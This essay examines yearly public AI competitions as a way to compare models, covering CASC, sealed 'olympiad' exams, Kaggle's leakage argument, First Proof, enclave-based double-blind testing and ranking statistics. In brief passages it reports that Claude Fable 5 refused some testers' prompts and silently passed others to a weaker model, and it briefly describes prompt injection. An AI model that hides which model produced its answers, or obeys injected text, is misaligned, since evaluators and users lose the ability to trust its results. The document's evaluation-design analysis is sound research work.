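# Yearly Public Competitions for Comparing AI Systems, and the Delay Before Their Results Appear

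## What a yearly AI competition is

In a yearly AI competition, held about once a year, organisers give the same tasks to AI systems from different teams and score them all under published rules. Researchers have run such contests for decades, for chatbots, theorem provers, game-playing programs and many other kinds of system. The format is relevant to today's large AI models because many of their reported scores come from the companies that make them, and scores from two companies are hard to compare.

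OpenAI and Anthropic published slightly different scores for the same models on AutomationBench, a test made up of business workflows. Anthropic's table gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% and its own Claude Fable 5 17.1%, while OpenAI's gives Sol 18.1% and Fable 5 17.4%, according to separate articles by Vellum, a software company that writes about model releases. Sol leads by 2.5 points in Anthropic's table and 0.7 in OpenAI's. Different settings are a likelier explanation than bias, since each company reported a lower score for its own model than its rival did. Anthropic, for instance, counted a zero wherever Fable 5's safeguards interrupted a task.

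Models are harder to compare when they also run inside different software. R&D World (2026) compiled a table from the two companies' launch documents. It lists Fable 5 at 84.3% on a test called Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, the latter "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding tool. Readers can't tell from the table whether the 0.9-point difference comes from the model or the tool.

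The test harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, enforces limits and records its answers, and it can change a score considerably. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test by the ARC Prize organisation under the standard harness, and 99.9% under one from OpenAI that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In one comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports using a generic harness "for a fair comparison". This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI still chose the conditions for a test of its own model, whereas in a competition the organisers choose them.

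### One cycle, from rules to results

One example is CASC, a yearly contest for automated theorem provers, which are programs that take a set of axioms and a conjecture and search for a proof without human help. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) sets out the rules of the thirty-first contest, held in Lisbon on 27 July 2026 with 23 systems.

The organisers first publish the rules and deadlines, and teams register. Each team then delivers its program and source code by the freeze date, after which nobody may alter an entry. In 2025, the timetable of TPTP, the project behind the contest's problem library, set delivery for 8 July and the start of the contest for 10 a.m. on 30 July. The only exception to the freeze was for repairs to provers that failed a test. The organisers test each prover beforehand on some false statements, and a team whose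 program claims to prove one must repair it or withdraw. In 2025 such teams had until 15 July.

The problems come from a new release of the library, which the organisers make public only once the contest has started. Tasks are called sealed if they stay secret until the entries are final. CASC's tasks are only partly sealed. The draw favours new problems until they fill half of each category or run out, and the rest are older problems that any team could have practised on. To protect against this, the organisers strip out comments from the older problems, shuffle the order of the formulas, and forbid programs to store information about particular problems. They also leave out problems that nearly every system would solve and those that probably none would, since neither kind helps distinguish between the entrants.

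All the ranked programs run on the same type of computer, with one processor each and the same time limit of at least two minutes per problem. The winner in each division is the program that solves the most problems and prints an acceptable proof or model for each. The contest takes about six hours, and in 2025 Sutcliffe invited people to watch the results come in online (*30th CADE ATP System Competition ... Live!*).

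Those results are provisional. After the event, the organisers check the solutions and test every program on the whole library, and they can change the ranking or disqualify a system until the report comes out. The journal report on the 2025 contest, *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition-CASC-30* (Sutcliffe, 2026), appeared on 9 July 2026, eighteen days before the next contest began. Machine translation also has a provisional ranking followed by an official one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released an automatic ranking in August 2025, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that the official ranking, from human judges, would replace it.

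How current a competition's results are therefore depends on the day a model comes out, the freeze date, and the day the results appear. A model's release-to-result delay is the time from its public release to the publication of its score. For a contest like CASC, one has to specify whether that publication is the live table or the checked report. A team that misses the freeze date waits for the next round, which after Lisbon is in August 2027, according to TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*.

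Some organisers have participants run their own systems. The team behind DCASE, a yearly challenge in analysing sound recordings, ran the participants' code in the first edition and found it very time-consuming, according to *A decade of DCASE* (2024). Since then, participants have received the evaluation recordings two to four weeks before the deadline and sent back their systems' outputs. This is much less work for the organisers, but the freeze is weaker because teams can keep adjusting their systems while they have the recordings, though not the answers.

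With large language models, organisers only partly control the choice. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so organisers can run it themselves. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so testers send it questions over the internet and depend on the developer for what answers them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some of independent testers' prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Many frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, are closed, so a contest that includes them has to accept some dependence on their developers.

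### Benchmarks, shared tasks and competitions

Suppose a company releases a language model, M, on 1 March. Four kinds of test could put a number on it.

An open benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone may run at any time, so a model can have a score the same day. In *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, Cohn says the main advantage is that earlier results are readily available for comparison. The weakness is that the model's developer can also see the tasks. Test questions, or close copies of them, may have ended up in the model's training data, which is called contamination. The score doesn't distinguish answers the model remembered from those it worked out.

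A private benchmark belongs to one organisation, which keeps the tasks to itself. A trading firm might try M on its own programming problems within days. Contamination is less of a worry, but outsiders can't check the result. For example, OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra quotes the trading firm Jane Street on the model's "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks".

In a shared task, researchers announce a specific problem, hand out practice data and later score everyone's system on data with hidden answers. The organisers of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting false statements in language models' output, released practice data on 16 May 2026 but never released the test sets. Participants filled in a template program, which the organisers ran. M's developer could enter, but would probably tune M for the task first, so the score would be for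 the tuned version. Ranking systems isn't the only aim. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that a good shared task forces researchers to agree, at least temporarily, on what the problem is and what counts as a solution.

In a yearly competition, the organisers would wait until the next freeze date and then test M on the same tasks as every other entry, under conditions they set. General capability is how well a system does across many kinds of task, including kinds it was not prepared for. To measure it, the organisers need a collection of different tasks, called a task battery.

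| Format | Who knows the tasks beforehand | Who runs the test | When M can have a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark | Anyone, including M's developer | Anyone | On the day of release |
| Private benchmark | The owner | The owner | Whenever the owner gets to it |
| Shared task | Entrants know the type of problem but not the test answers | The organisers, or entrants who send in outputs | After that task's deadline |
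| Yearly competition with sealed tasks | The organisers | Usually the organisers | After the next contest |

The last two formats overlap, since DCASE and the translation contest are both shared tasks and yearly competitions. A shared task differs from a test of general capability mostly in how much the entrants know in advance. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed yearly exam, points out that shared tasks are meant to measure adaptation to a known target.

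### Contests for one skill and contests for many

The Loebner Prize was a conversation contest based on the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston on 8 November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The prize committee realised that no program could pass the real test, so it confined each conversation to a single topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, and ranked all eight from least to most human.

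On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. The $1,500 prize went to Joseph Weintraub, whose program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so even nonsense was on topic. Five of the ten judges thought the program was a person. Shieber thought that Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win, and also that the competition had no clear purpose. The contest still ran until 2019. It is a useful warning about the whole format, because the entrants faced the same judges under the same rules, which made their scores comparable, but the scores revealed little about intelligence.

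CASC is just as narrow, since it tests proof and disproof in classical logic and ranks systems only within divisions for particular types of problem. But the organisers can check a proof, so a program gets no credit for an invalid one. ImageNet, the image-recognition contest of the 2010s, also tested a single skill.

The International General Game Playing Competition ran from 2005 to 2016 and had a broader target, systems that learn to play many games "given only the descriptions of the game rules" (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*). Ten to fifteen programs entered each year. At the start of a match, each program received the rules in a formal language, time to prepare and a time limit per move. The games included checkers on a cylindrical board and nine simultaneous games of tic-tac-toe. The best eight programs from an open preliminary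 round advanced to knockout matches, typically of three different games each.

Unfamiliar games exposed faults that a fixed game might have hidden. Cluneplayer, the first champion, used the preparation time to work out which rules of thumb suited the game. In the second year's final, it chose to restrict its opponent's moves. Genesereth and Björnsson recall that the game was a variant of checkers with forced moves, and that the best way the program could find to restrict its opponent was to give away its own pieces. The main advance came from CadiaPlayer, which won three times with a method that plays a position out to the end many times, partly at random, and averages the results. Almost every general game player soon used some version of it. The range of games was still limited, since every game was finite and the players knew the full state of the board.

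The General Video Game Playing Competition later applied the idea to video games, using ten new games that only the organisers knew. The Animal-AI Olympics was similarly broad, with tasks from research on animal cognition. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) wanted to go further. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, they argued that no single test could be definitive because intelligence has many dimensions, and they called for a suite of tests called the "Turing Championships". The proposals they collected ranged from school science exams to building something from a bag of parts.

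### What people expected contests to show

Cohn's chapter, from about 2021, is a good record of how researchers saw AI systems and competitions before today's models. It describes AI systems as brittle and generally limited to a narrow set of problems. That description is dated, since one model now writes software, translates and answers medical questions. Cohn's argument for competitions has held up better. Cohn says they give a "relatively objective" measure of the state of the art because someone other than a system's developers sets the test, and that reason applies to any kind of system. Cohn also says contests draw researchers into a field and give them failures to work on for the following year.

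The chapter raises serious objections to competitions. They tend to reward small improvements over new ideas, and once the criteria are public, developers optimise for them and neglect the more general system that the test was meant to encourage. Cohn proposes unseen tests and several conflicting criteria, which no entrant could satisfy by tuning for just one. Cohn also reports Shieber's argument against yearly prizes, which is that a prize should be awarded only when somebody meets an absolute standard. A yearly ranking has a winner even when every entry is poor, as in Boston in 1991. This matters less for comparing models than for awarding prizes, provided that the organisers publish the scores as well as the ranking.

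Setting the difficulty is another problem. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which noun a pronoun refers to, in sentences where only common sense settles the answer. At a contest in 2016, no system did well enough in the first round to reach the second. By 2020, the best language models scored around 90% on a standard set of 273 such questions, and researchers were asking for a harder test.

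## The case for a sealed yearly exam, and its weak points

Two recent papers argue that competitions test today's AI models better than fixed benchmarks do. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, March 2026) proposes a contest modelled on the school olympiads, where contestants prepare broadly and first see the problems on the day. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

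### The olympiad protocol

Cruz and Aji have three complaints about published scores. Test questions may have been in the training data, small choices about prompts and settings can change the result, and a developer can test many versions of a model and report only the best. Researchers have found evidence of all three. Most steps of the protocol deal with one of these complaints, and the remaining steps deal with problems that secrecy creates.

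| Step | What the organisers do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Invite proposals for "difficult tasks for LLMs", and bar the authors of tasks from entering models | A test that reflects one committee's taste, and entrants who know the questions |
| Curation | Choose varied tasks, screen them for near-copies of existing material, and look for loopholes in the scoring | Contamination, and marks for exploiting a badly written task |
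| Sealing | Let only a small committee see the tasks, and publish a hash of the encrypted files | Leaks, and changes to the tasks after the scores are in |
| Syllabus | Publish the formats, time limits, tool rules and scoring method in advance | Failures on technicalities, and rules invented afterwards |
| Freeze | Take one final version of each entry before anyone outside the committee sees a task | Tuning for the test, and picking the best of many attempts |
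| Central run | Put every entry through one test harness | Differences in score that come from settings |
| Release | Publish the tasks, scoring code and harness | Mistakes that outsiders could not otherwise find |

A task proposal would take a page or two to describe the format of the questions and answers, the scoring method, the source of the data, the running cost, and the kinds of mistake the task should reveal. In one made-up example, a model gets a question and a few passages of evidence. It must answer from the passages or abstain, and it loses marks for an answer they don't support. Cruz and Aji prefer tasks that a program can score. They would use human judges sparingly, and wouldn't tell them where each answer came from.

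The published hash works like a tamper-evident seal. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. The organisers pack the tasks and the scoring code into an archive, encrypt it, and publish the hash before testing begins. The hash reveals nothing about the tasks. After the contest they release the archive and the key, and anyone can check that the hash matches. A match means nobody has swapped a question or altered an answer since the organisers published the hash.

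A matching hash doesn't show who read the tasks beforehand. A committee member could email the questions to someone at an AI company without changing the archive. The only protection against this is organisational. *LLM Olympiad* recommends that different people set the rules, hold the tasks, run the models and write the report, under a published policy on conflicts of interest.

Many shared tasks already hide their test questions. Cruz and Aji would also hide the types of task, so that entrants wouldn't know whether to expect reasoning, information extraction or something else. Hiding the types matters because a developer can prepare for a type of question without seeing any of the questions. If everyone knew that half the marks were for turning incident reports into database entries, a team could write thousands of practice reports and tune its model on them, and its score would go up even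 if the model had improved at nothing else. When the types are secret, a team has to spread its preparation over everything the exam might contain, which brings the score closer to a measure of general capability. The effect will probably weaken over the years, since each year's tasks become public and entrants can learn what the committee likes.

Hiding the type of task also means a capable model may fail because the format is unfamiliar. The syllabus is meant to prevent this, under the slogan "surprise in content, predictability in rules". A sample syllabus limits each question to 12,000 characters and each answer to 1,000 characters and 30 seconds, and sets the overall score as the plain average of the task scores.

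Entries would compete in two tracks. The model track is for a language model with as little extra software as possible and no tools. The system track is for a model together with search, other tools, or a program that divides up the work. If both kinds of entry shared one ranking, readers couldn't tell whether the winner had a better model or a better search engine. Systems also have failures of their own, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a document and the model obeys it as an instruction. The organisers would therefore route every tool request through their own gateway, log it, and cap the number of requests, which in the sample is three per question.

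Even if every entry uses the same harness, the organisers must decide beforehand what happens when a model runs out of time or a connection fails. Many models give different answers to the same question on different tries, so the rules must also set the number of runs and how to combine the results. If the organisers found a bug during the contest, they would announce it, fix it and rerun every entry.

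### Kaggle's argument for testing everyone at once

In traditional machine learning, researchers test whether a model generalises by splitting one collection of data at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. A good score means that the model can handle more data of the same kind. Sculley and colleagues want a stricter test for large language models, with tasks unlike anything in the model's training data. It is very hard to show that a question meets this standard when the model was trained on much of the internet.

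They therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, that testers consider a test "leaked the moment it has been shared online or sent over the wire", including to a closed model. Many developers offer settings that stop them from keeping customers' prompts, but a tester who relies on those settings is trusting the developer not to change its policy and every employee who handles the data to follow it without error.

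The simplest argument for competitions is that each question has to be new only once if every model answers it at the same time. Suppose a tester writes 200 new questions in January and sends them to a company's model. If the company releases a successor in March and the tester sends it the same questions, the second score is suspect, because the company has had the questions for two months. If the tester had instead sent them to twenty companies' models on one day in January, none of those models could have trained on them, and the twenty scores would be comparable. The questions couldn't be reused after that.

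Cruz and Aji hope that other researchers will reuse the olympiad's tasks after their release, but by Kaggle's standard, a later model's score on those tasks would mean little. Re-running the original entries would still be a good check on the organisers, at least for the open-weight models.

Some contests go further and use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the organisers can't leak them. Scientists often know the sequence of amino acids that makes up a protein without knowing what the protein does. In 2023 the organisers of CAFA 5, a contest on Kaggle, asked entrants to predict the functions of such proteins. Nearly 2,000 people in 1,625 teams took part. Months after the deadline, the organisers scored the predictions against functions that laboratories had published in the meantime.

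Sculley and colleagues call this design "reasonably leak-proof". "Reasonably" is a fair qualification, since a laboratory may know a result some time before publishing it. The organisers also have to wait for the answers, and they can score only the proteins that somebody happened to study.

Organisers can also collect the questions after the deadline. In a contest that used conversations from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, entrants built programs to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The organisers then tested the programs on conversations that took place after the deadline. The Konwinski Prize did the same with newly reported software problems. This method is most useful where new questions and answers keep appearing on their own. For a logic puzzle or a writing task, somebody still has to invent new material and keep it secret, as the olympiad's organisers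 would.

Sculley and colleagues have a stake in their conclusion. Ten of the eleven authors work at Kaggle, and Sculley did this work while there. They recommend that researchers rely more on established competition platforms, of which Kaggle is one. They acknowledge that Google owns Kaggle, and Google also develops the Gemini models, which such contests might rank. Their reasoning about leaks seems sound, and readers can check it themselves. The claim that contests are the "gold standard" goes further, and the paper supports it mostly by describing well-designed contests. It doesn't compare contest results with benchmark scores to see which better predicts how models do on later work.

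The contests it describes also differ from a test of general capability because, as in any shared task, CAFA's entrants knew what they would be predicting and built programs to do it. The argument for testing in parallel also applies to general-purpose models, but measuring general capability also requires the hidden task types that Cruz and Aji propose.

### The closest things to a trial

Cruz and Aji report no results from a real event and say the protocol needs a pilot. They suggest 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. One of their criteria for success is that an outside group can reproduce some of the results or run the harness on a new model. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run such a pilot, but two events have used parts of the design.

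The closer one is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they haven't published. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) posted ten questions with encrypted answers, and released the answers on the 13th. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody verified how much human help the AI systems had. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round, in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. Each entry was a program that called publicly available models. It ran on a fresh rented machine that the organisers controlled, and had 24 hours to return proofs for ten problems without further help. The organisers gave the proofs random animal names so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written them. Afterwards they published the problems, the human and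 machine proofs, the referees' reports and the logs.

They repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems and the five systems listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on AI and formal mathematics, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Systems lost marks for wrong answers in this round, and Siege left some problems unanswered.

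These results are a good argument for separate tracks. ProofCouncil is an academic team's program that combines GPT-6 Astra with several other models, and MerLean uses GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was therefore involved in scores of nine, seven and four. Money explains part of the difference between the top scores. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof (2026).

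First Proof shows that a small team can write unpublished problems, run frozen entries under its own control and release nearly everything. It doesn't test the olympiad's most distinctive feature, hidden task types. Every entrant knew that the questions would be research mathematics, and two of the academic systems were elaborate procedures for writing and checking proofs.

The other event, in August 2026, is a track for AI models at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students. Under the published rules (IOAI, 2026), developers receive the tasks when the students start, run their own models, and have six hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Staff may start a run and restart a failed server, but they may not correct the model's work. The track is not a one-shot exam, because an entry may make up to 50 submissions per problem.

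This arrangement relies much more on trust than First Proof does. Developers have the tasks while their models work on them, without the organisers present. As a safeguard, the jury gives awards only to open-weight and publicly accessible models whose results it can reproduce. But each participating company may propose one member of the jury, whereas Cruz and Aji would keep entrants away from the sealed tasks. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, hosts the tasks, submissions and scoring, and Google's models are allowed to compete.

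### Closed models

The olympiad's guarantees are strongest for open-weight models. The developer submits a package containing the model, and the organisers run it on their own machines. They know which files they ran, can cut the internet connection, and can run the same files again next year.

For a closed model, the organisers have only the developer's promise not to update it during the contest. Without the organisers' knowledge, the developer might change the model halfway through, add forbidden tools, or pass difficult questions to a different model. Some of this can happen without intent to cheat, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model.

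Cruz and Aji suggest asking some questions twice. If a model converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and to 0.75% the second, the organisers flag the entry as unstable. This could catch a sudden change, but ordinary randomness would also trigger the flag, and a service that always sent hard questions to the same hidden helper would pass. Cruz and Aji concede that their safeguards can't detect hidden routing or undisclosed tools, so they propose ranking open-weight and closed models separately and labelling the closed ranking as less certain. That seems right, though the uncertainty matters more to a researcher who wants to know what one particular model can do than to a customer who wants to know how well a product works and may not care how many models are behind it.

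The models that organisers can check best may not be the ones people most want to compare. Humanize, which solved nothing in October, was First Proof's first system built on an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. One system in one field is weak evidence of how large the gap is, but First Proof considered it large enough to test the two kinds of system separately in January 2027. A contest limited to open-weight models would offer better guarantees but much less information about the frontier.

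Closed models also make it hard to keep the questions secret, even before the contest. Organisers need to know whether a task is too easy, and the obvious way to find out is to try it on current models. When Abouzaid and colleagues tested the questions for the first round, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, the problem writers used only models available under an agreement that no data would be kept. This ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was later tested in the contest itself. The models they did try solved none of the ten problems. By Kaggle's rule, all ten counted as leaked in April, a month before the contest. That rule may be too strict to be practical, but an organiser who relaxes it is relying on a contract to keep the questions secret.

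It may be technically possible to hide the exam questions from the developer and the model from the testers. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test of a Google model that did both. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method. The test runs inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, both sides request a hash of all the software running inside the enclave. The processor signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that its manufacturer burned into it. If the hash matches the agreed software, the developer sends in the model and the testers send in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

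In the pilot, staff of AVERI, an institute that checks AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a test by the consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second private test on the same model.

In a contest, this would address both problems with closed models, because the developer wouldn't see the questions and the signed hash would show whether the software had changed. But the pilot fell short of that. The engineers couldn't replace all of Google's proprietary code, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the software. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, and in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. Trask and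 colleagues acknowledge the uninspected code and the extra trust in Google, and plan to work on both.

The largest models are another obstacle, because they need many connected machines and the pilot used a single graphics processor. A contest would also have to check that the model inside the enclave was the version customers get.

### Mistakes, costs and missing entrants

Kaggle's record shows how easily organisers give answers away. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could read the answers from the file dates. A subtler clue came from the synthetic alien signals that the organisers had added to real recordings. They had calculated these signals at a lower numerical precision, and the tiny difference in the averages was enough to tell files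 with added signals from those without. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, some teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues stress that competent and careful people made these mistakes.

They reply that a competition is also a good place to discover such faults, because thousands of teams study and discuss the same data. That argument is weaker for a sealed exam, because nobody outside the committee sees the tasks until the contest is over. But a frozen model that sees each question once has much less chance to exploit a stray clue than a team that studies the data for weeks.

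Cruz and Aji propose running every entry again if the harness was faulty. This also causes a problem with closed models, because their developers have received the questions by then. If only the scoring was faulty, the organisers can re-mark the old answers. If the fault affected the answers themselves, the organisers have to either trust the developers not to have changed anything between the two runs or write new questions. Some faults are left as gaps in the results. In First Proof's second round, a technical failure left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so the referees had 39 proofs to grade instead of 40.

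Good tasks take a lot of expert time. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year, because each has to arise in real research, have a short proof and remain unpublished. For the second round, the authors also had to write out complete solutions and promise not to work for AI companies from March to September. The organisers recruited thirty referees, three for each of the ten problems, who met at Harvard for two days. The bill for GPT-6 Astra in the third round was small by comparison, at $36.

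Questions with answers that a program can check would be much cheaper to mark, but someone still has to write them, and they serve as a sealed test only once. *LLM Olympiad* offers task authors public credit, a publication that others can cite, and perhaps prizes. These rewards are modest, given that task authors must keep their work secret and cannot enter a model. Cruz and Aji accept that recruiting authors for an unproven event will be difficult. With too few tasks, the ranking would also depend heavily on which skills the committee happened to include.

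The strongest developers may decide not to enter. A company with a leading model already has launch-day scores it chose itself, and a poor result in a public contest could embarrass it. Cruz and Aji offer entrants an independent result to cite, with a score for each task, but a small team would probably value this more than a large company would. Large companies may still take part sometimes, as they have in First Proof. OpenAI's model took part in the second and third rounds, and Anthropic supplied a system for the third. Both companies have also given the project unrestricted donations, which it says it uses only for scientific and outreach work. The referees don't know which system wrote a proof, which is a reasonable safeguard.

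Organisers can test a public model without the developer entering it, by paying for access like any other customer. Google had no entry in October, but ProofCouncil used one of its Gemini models, among others. The gap in coverage is larger for unreleased models, which First Proof excludes because its aim is to inform people about systems they could use.

IOAI admits unreleased models, at most one per organisation, but ranks them for reference only and gives them no award. It publishes each entry's percentile but not the underlying scores. This should make entering less risky for a company that fears a bad result, but readers can't tell from a percentile how far first place was ahead of second.

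## Turning many tasks into one ranking, and comparing years

A contest with ten tasks gives each entry ten scores, but most readers want to know who won, so the organisers have to combine the scores. How they do this can change the result. A single ranking also doesn't show whether the winner was good at nearly everything, far ahead on two tasks, or lucky in the committee's choice of tasks.

### The I-athlon

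In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) proposed a test modelled on the decathlon, where an athlete can have the best total without winning any event. Their contest would have separate events for abilities such as planning, translation and understanding images. In one event, a system would have to put the shuffled frames of a video back in order. Programs would generate and mark the tests as far as possible, so that winning would not depend on impressing a human judge.

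Adams and colleagues wanted each event to test a few abilities together. If every event tested only one, a team could build a narrow program for each and add a switch to choose among them. Such a system might do well in every event without any ability that carries over between events. Combining abilities makes this harder, but a team that knows the events in advance could still build a program for each combination. Hiding the task types, as *LLM Olympiad* proposes, is probably better protection.

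All events would use the same five-level scale. Levels one to four represent human proficiency, based on the results of large numbers of people who take the same tests, and level five is a set margin above the best human level. The shared scale addresses the problem that 70% on an easy task and 70% on a hard one are different achievements. But two systems that both reach level five get the same mark, even if one performs much better. Adams and colleagues accept that some events should count for more than others, and that people may find it difficult to agree on the weights.

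### How the scoring rule can pick the winner

Suppose system A scores 90 on three tasks and 30 on the fourth, while system B scores 76 on all four.

| | Four task scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75 | 68.4 | 90 | 1.25 |
| B | 76, 76, 76, 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 1.75 |

B wins on the mean by one point, although A is better at three of the four tasks. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises A's one bad result more heavily than the mean does. A wins on the median and on average rank. *LLM Olympiad*'s sample syllabus uses the plain mean, so B would win under it.

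If the aim is to measure general capability, B is arguably better because it has no serious weakness. But a user who never needs the fourth task would be better off with A. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that averaging favours well-rounded models, which may not be what practitioners want.

Ranking by position avoids comparing marks from different tasks, but the winner can then depend on which other systems enter. Suppose three weak systems join the contest and score 40, 50 and 60 on every task. They all beat A on the fourth task, so A drops to fifth place there and its average rank becomes 2. B's average rank is still 1.75, so B now wins, even though A's and B's answers are the same as before.

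Researchers have also disagreed about whether to combine scores using the mean or the median. Dehghani and colleagues describe a shift towards the median for systems that play Atari video games, because in a few games the programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, and those games dominate the mean. In medical imaging contests, rankings based on the mean were more stable than those based on the median. No rule seems best for every contest, so organisers should at least choose one before they see the scores, and publish the score for each task.

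### Two kinds of sampling error

Even a score on a single task is an estimate. If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, it would probably get a slightly different score on another 500 questions of the same kind. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.7, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 500 questions and about 9 for 100.

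Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same questions, as they do in a contest. Suppose two models differ on only 60 of 500 questions, and the first gets 35 of those right while the second gets 25. The first model leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3, so its lead could still be luck. If the models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would have been nearly 6.

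These margins only cover how a model would do on more questions from the same tasks. General capability also includes how it would do on other tasks, and a contest with ten tasks has a sample of only ten for estimating that. *LLM Olympiad* suggests five to ten tasks for a pilot. If the gap between two models varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin on the average gap is about 12 points with five tasks and about 7 with ten. Adding questions to each task hardly reduces this margin. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of everything that counts as general capability, which no committee can draw.

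Dehghani and colleagues measured how the choice of tasks affects rankings on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They took the scores of about 55 models and ranked the models again for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three places. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores may have been unusually close, which would make the order easier to change, though the leading models in a contest often have close scores too.

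The same happened in computer vision. Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 models on 19 image tasks in three groups, covering ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the structure of a scene. Each group had a different best model. On some tasks, models that ranked higher overall even tended to do worse.

A long list of tasks can also be narrower than it seems. GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, was meant to test general language understanding, but seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours one kind of model design. In the image collection, two tasks use the same pictures, which gives those pictures extra weight in the average.

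Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks more carefully. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of shortening a benchmark without changing the order of the systems. Its "tasks" are single problems within a benchmark, so its results concern the choice of problems more than the choice of abilities. It measures agreement between the short and full versions with a correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Random selections preserved the order fairly well on average, but the worst case on a science coding benchmark was −0.19, which is no better than a random order. Problems of medium difficulty worked much better. Their worst result was 0.56, on the same benchmark, which has only a few such problems. This supports the practice in CASC, the theorem-proving contest, of leaving out the easiest and hardest problems.

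Cruz and Aji would set targets for the curation stage, such as at least one task each for extraction, reasoning, generation and robustness, to cover more abilities and prevent the worst imbalances. They accept that a small event would still be only a snapshot, and they recommend reporting mainly the scores for each task.

### How often the winner changes in medical imaging

The best evidence on the stability of contest rankings comes from medicine. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, surveyed 150 contests held through 2016. They also re-analysed 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline something, such as an organ, in a scan.

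They tested each ranking by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of the same size at random from the original test cases, so that some cases appear twice or more and others not at all. It works out the ranking on the new set and repeats this 1,000 times. If the winner often changes, first place depended heavily on which cases happened to be in the test. The winner was stable in only 21% of the tasks with the most common measure, the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's, and in 11% and 9% with two measures of the distance between the outlines.

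These two distance measures are almost the same. One takes the largest distance between the outlines, and the other leaves out the most extreme 5%. In one task, the program that ranked last of ten by the largest distance ranked first when the most extreme 5% was left out.

The winner of a language-model contest should depend less on individual test cases, since Cruz and Aji suggest at least 100 questions per task, whereas the median for the medical tasks was 20 cases. But more questions wouldn't settle disputes about the scoring rule or the expert answers. In the medical contests, the ranking of the programs often changed depending on which expert's markings of the same scans were used.

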